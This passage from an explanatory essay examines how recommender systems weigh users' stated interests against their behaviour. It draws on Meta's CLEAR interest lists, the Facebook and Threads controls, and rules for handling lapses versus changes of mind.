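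*Textual User Taste* (2026) is less favorable to text on its own. Compact numerical summaries of behavior predicted better than written profiles, though using both again gave the most consistent gains. The profiles came from the same behavior as the numerical summaries, so they could make that behavior easier to read but could not add a plan the person had never acted on. According to the paper, long-term measures of value to users don't exist yet.

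Judging these profiles by how well they predict choices can lead a developer to keep the wrong one. For the user who meant to watch documentaries on seven evenings out of ten but watched clips on seven, a profile that read "prefers clips" would predict more choices correctly than one that read "prefers documentaries". A written preference therefore scores worse on the usual test in exactly the cases where it contains something the log lacks. Better prediction for new users is useful, but it is evidence about intentions only if the developer checks the predictions against something other than choices, such as plans people stated earlier.

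### Meta's editable list of interests

Meta has deployed a much larger system of this kind on Instagram and Facebook, described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads a summary of someone's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "painting". The system drops any interest supported by fewer than three past actions and shows some of the rest to the user, who can delete them or add new ones. It stores these edits separately from its own guesses, and later guesses can't overwrite them.

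When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of the displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested in it, and another 29% had been passing interests. The first group made up about 5% of all the interests reviewed, so mistaking viewing for interest was an uncommon error among the interests that passed Meta's checks.

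That 5% is not a rate of lapses. It can include interests inferred from deliberate viewing, such as when someone watches wedding videos because a sister is getting married. It also misses some lapses, because the review asked whether the list was accurate, and a person trying to quit celebrity gossip would have to agree that "celebrity gossip" described their interests.

The most interesting numbers compare recommended Instagram videos that matched people's declared interests with the other recommended videos the same people saw.

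| | Matched a declared interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| "More of this" taps for each "less of this" tap | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Time spent per video | 10% lower | – |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | – |

People responded more positively to content they had asked for but spent less time on it. Ranking by watch time would therefore show them less of it, while ranking by likes would show them more. The choice between these measures therefore determines how much their requests count.

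This pattern could arise because people ask for one kind of video, such as pottery, but are drawn to another, such as fights in parking lots. The system also has little data on a newly declared interest, so it may pick worse videos for it, and a separate language model judged about 13% of the matched videos it sampled to be off topic. The requested videos might also be shorter. Nobody randomly assigned people to see one kind or the other, so the table doesn't show why the two sets of videos differ.

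Meta ran randomized tests of whether edits take effect. A newly added interest was 33.5 percentage points more likely to receive a matching video the same day when all three of the system's special components were on than when they were off. When the team switched the components off in a fixed order, removing the extra search for matching videos accounted for 13.7 of those points, removing the reserved places near the top of the feed for 11.1, and removing the ranking boost for matches for 8.7. The tests show that the feed responds to edits, but they did not measure whether users are better off when it does.

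### When a request and later behavior conflict

On October 13, 2026, Meta announced similar controls for Facebook. Users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Meta says that a request can change recommendations within the same session, but that the company combines requests with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next.

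In *CLEAR*, a person's edit to their list of interests takes priority over the system's later guesses, but a deleted topic can still appear in the feed because many other scores also determine what is shown. When Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues added a stronger filter for content similar to what people had rejected, some rejected interests still reappeared, but 11.8% fewer did so on the same day and 24% fewer after four weeks than with the existing filter alone.

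On Threads, another Meta app, a written request expires after three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* explains that this lets people follow an event without permanently changing their feeds.

Someone might ask on Monday for less celebrity gossip and then spend an hour on it on Friday. Each rule for handling the conflict between the request and the behavior is right for one kind of person.

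| Rule | If Friday was a lapse | If the person had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| The request holds until the person removes it | The feed keeps helping | The person has to find the setting again |
| The latest behavior wins | The request fails when it is most needed | The feed adjusts by itself |
| The request expires after three days | The person has to keep repeating it | The feed adjusts by itself |

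Few people open their settings, so a request that never expires could stay in effect for years after the person stopped wanting it. But if behavior overrode the request, someone who asked for help resisting a temptation could lose that help by giving in to it.

Trattner suggests treating requests differently depending on what users are promised. If someone pauses a topic for a month, it should stay paused for the month, even if they read an article about it in the second week. A softer "show less" could adapt to behavior if the platform explains this. He gives the example of a person who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. The person meant every click and now wants the articles to stop, which no analysis of the two weeks could have predicted.

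To learn from these conflicts, platforms could show a sample of users their old request the day after the hour of gossip and ask whether it still stands. Asking during the hour would reach people when they were least inclined to say yes. If most renewed the request, the platform would have reason to treat similar hours as lapses, at least among people who had asked for help. If most withdrew it, letting requests expire would be the better default.
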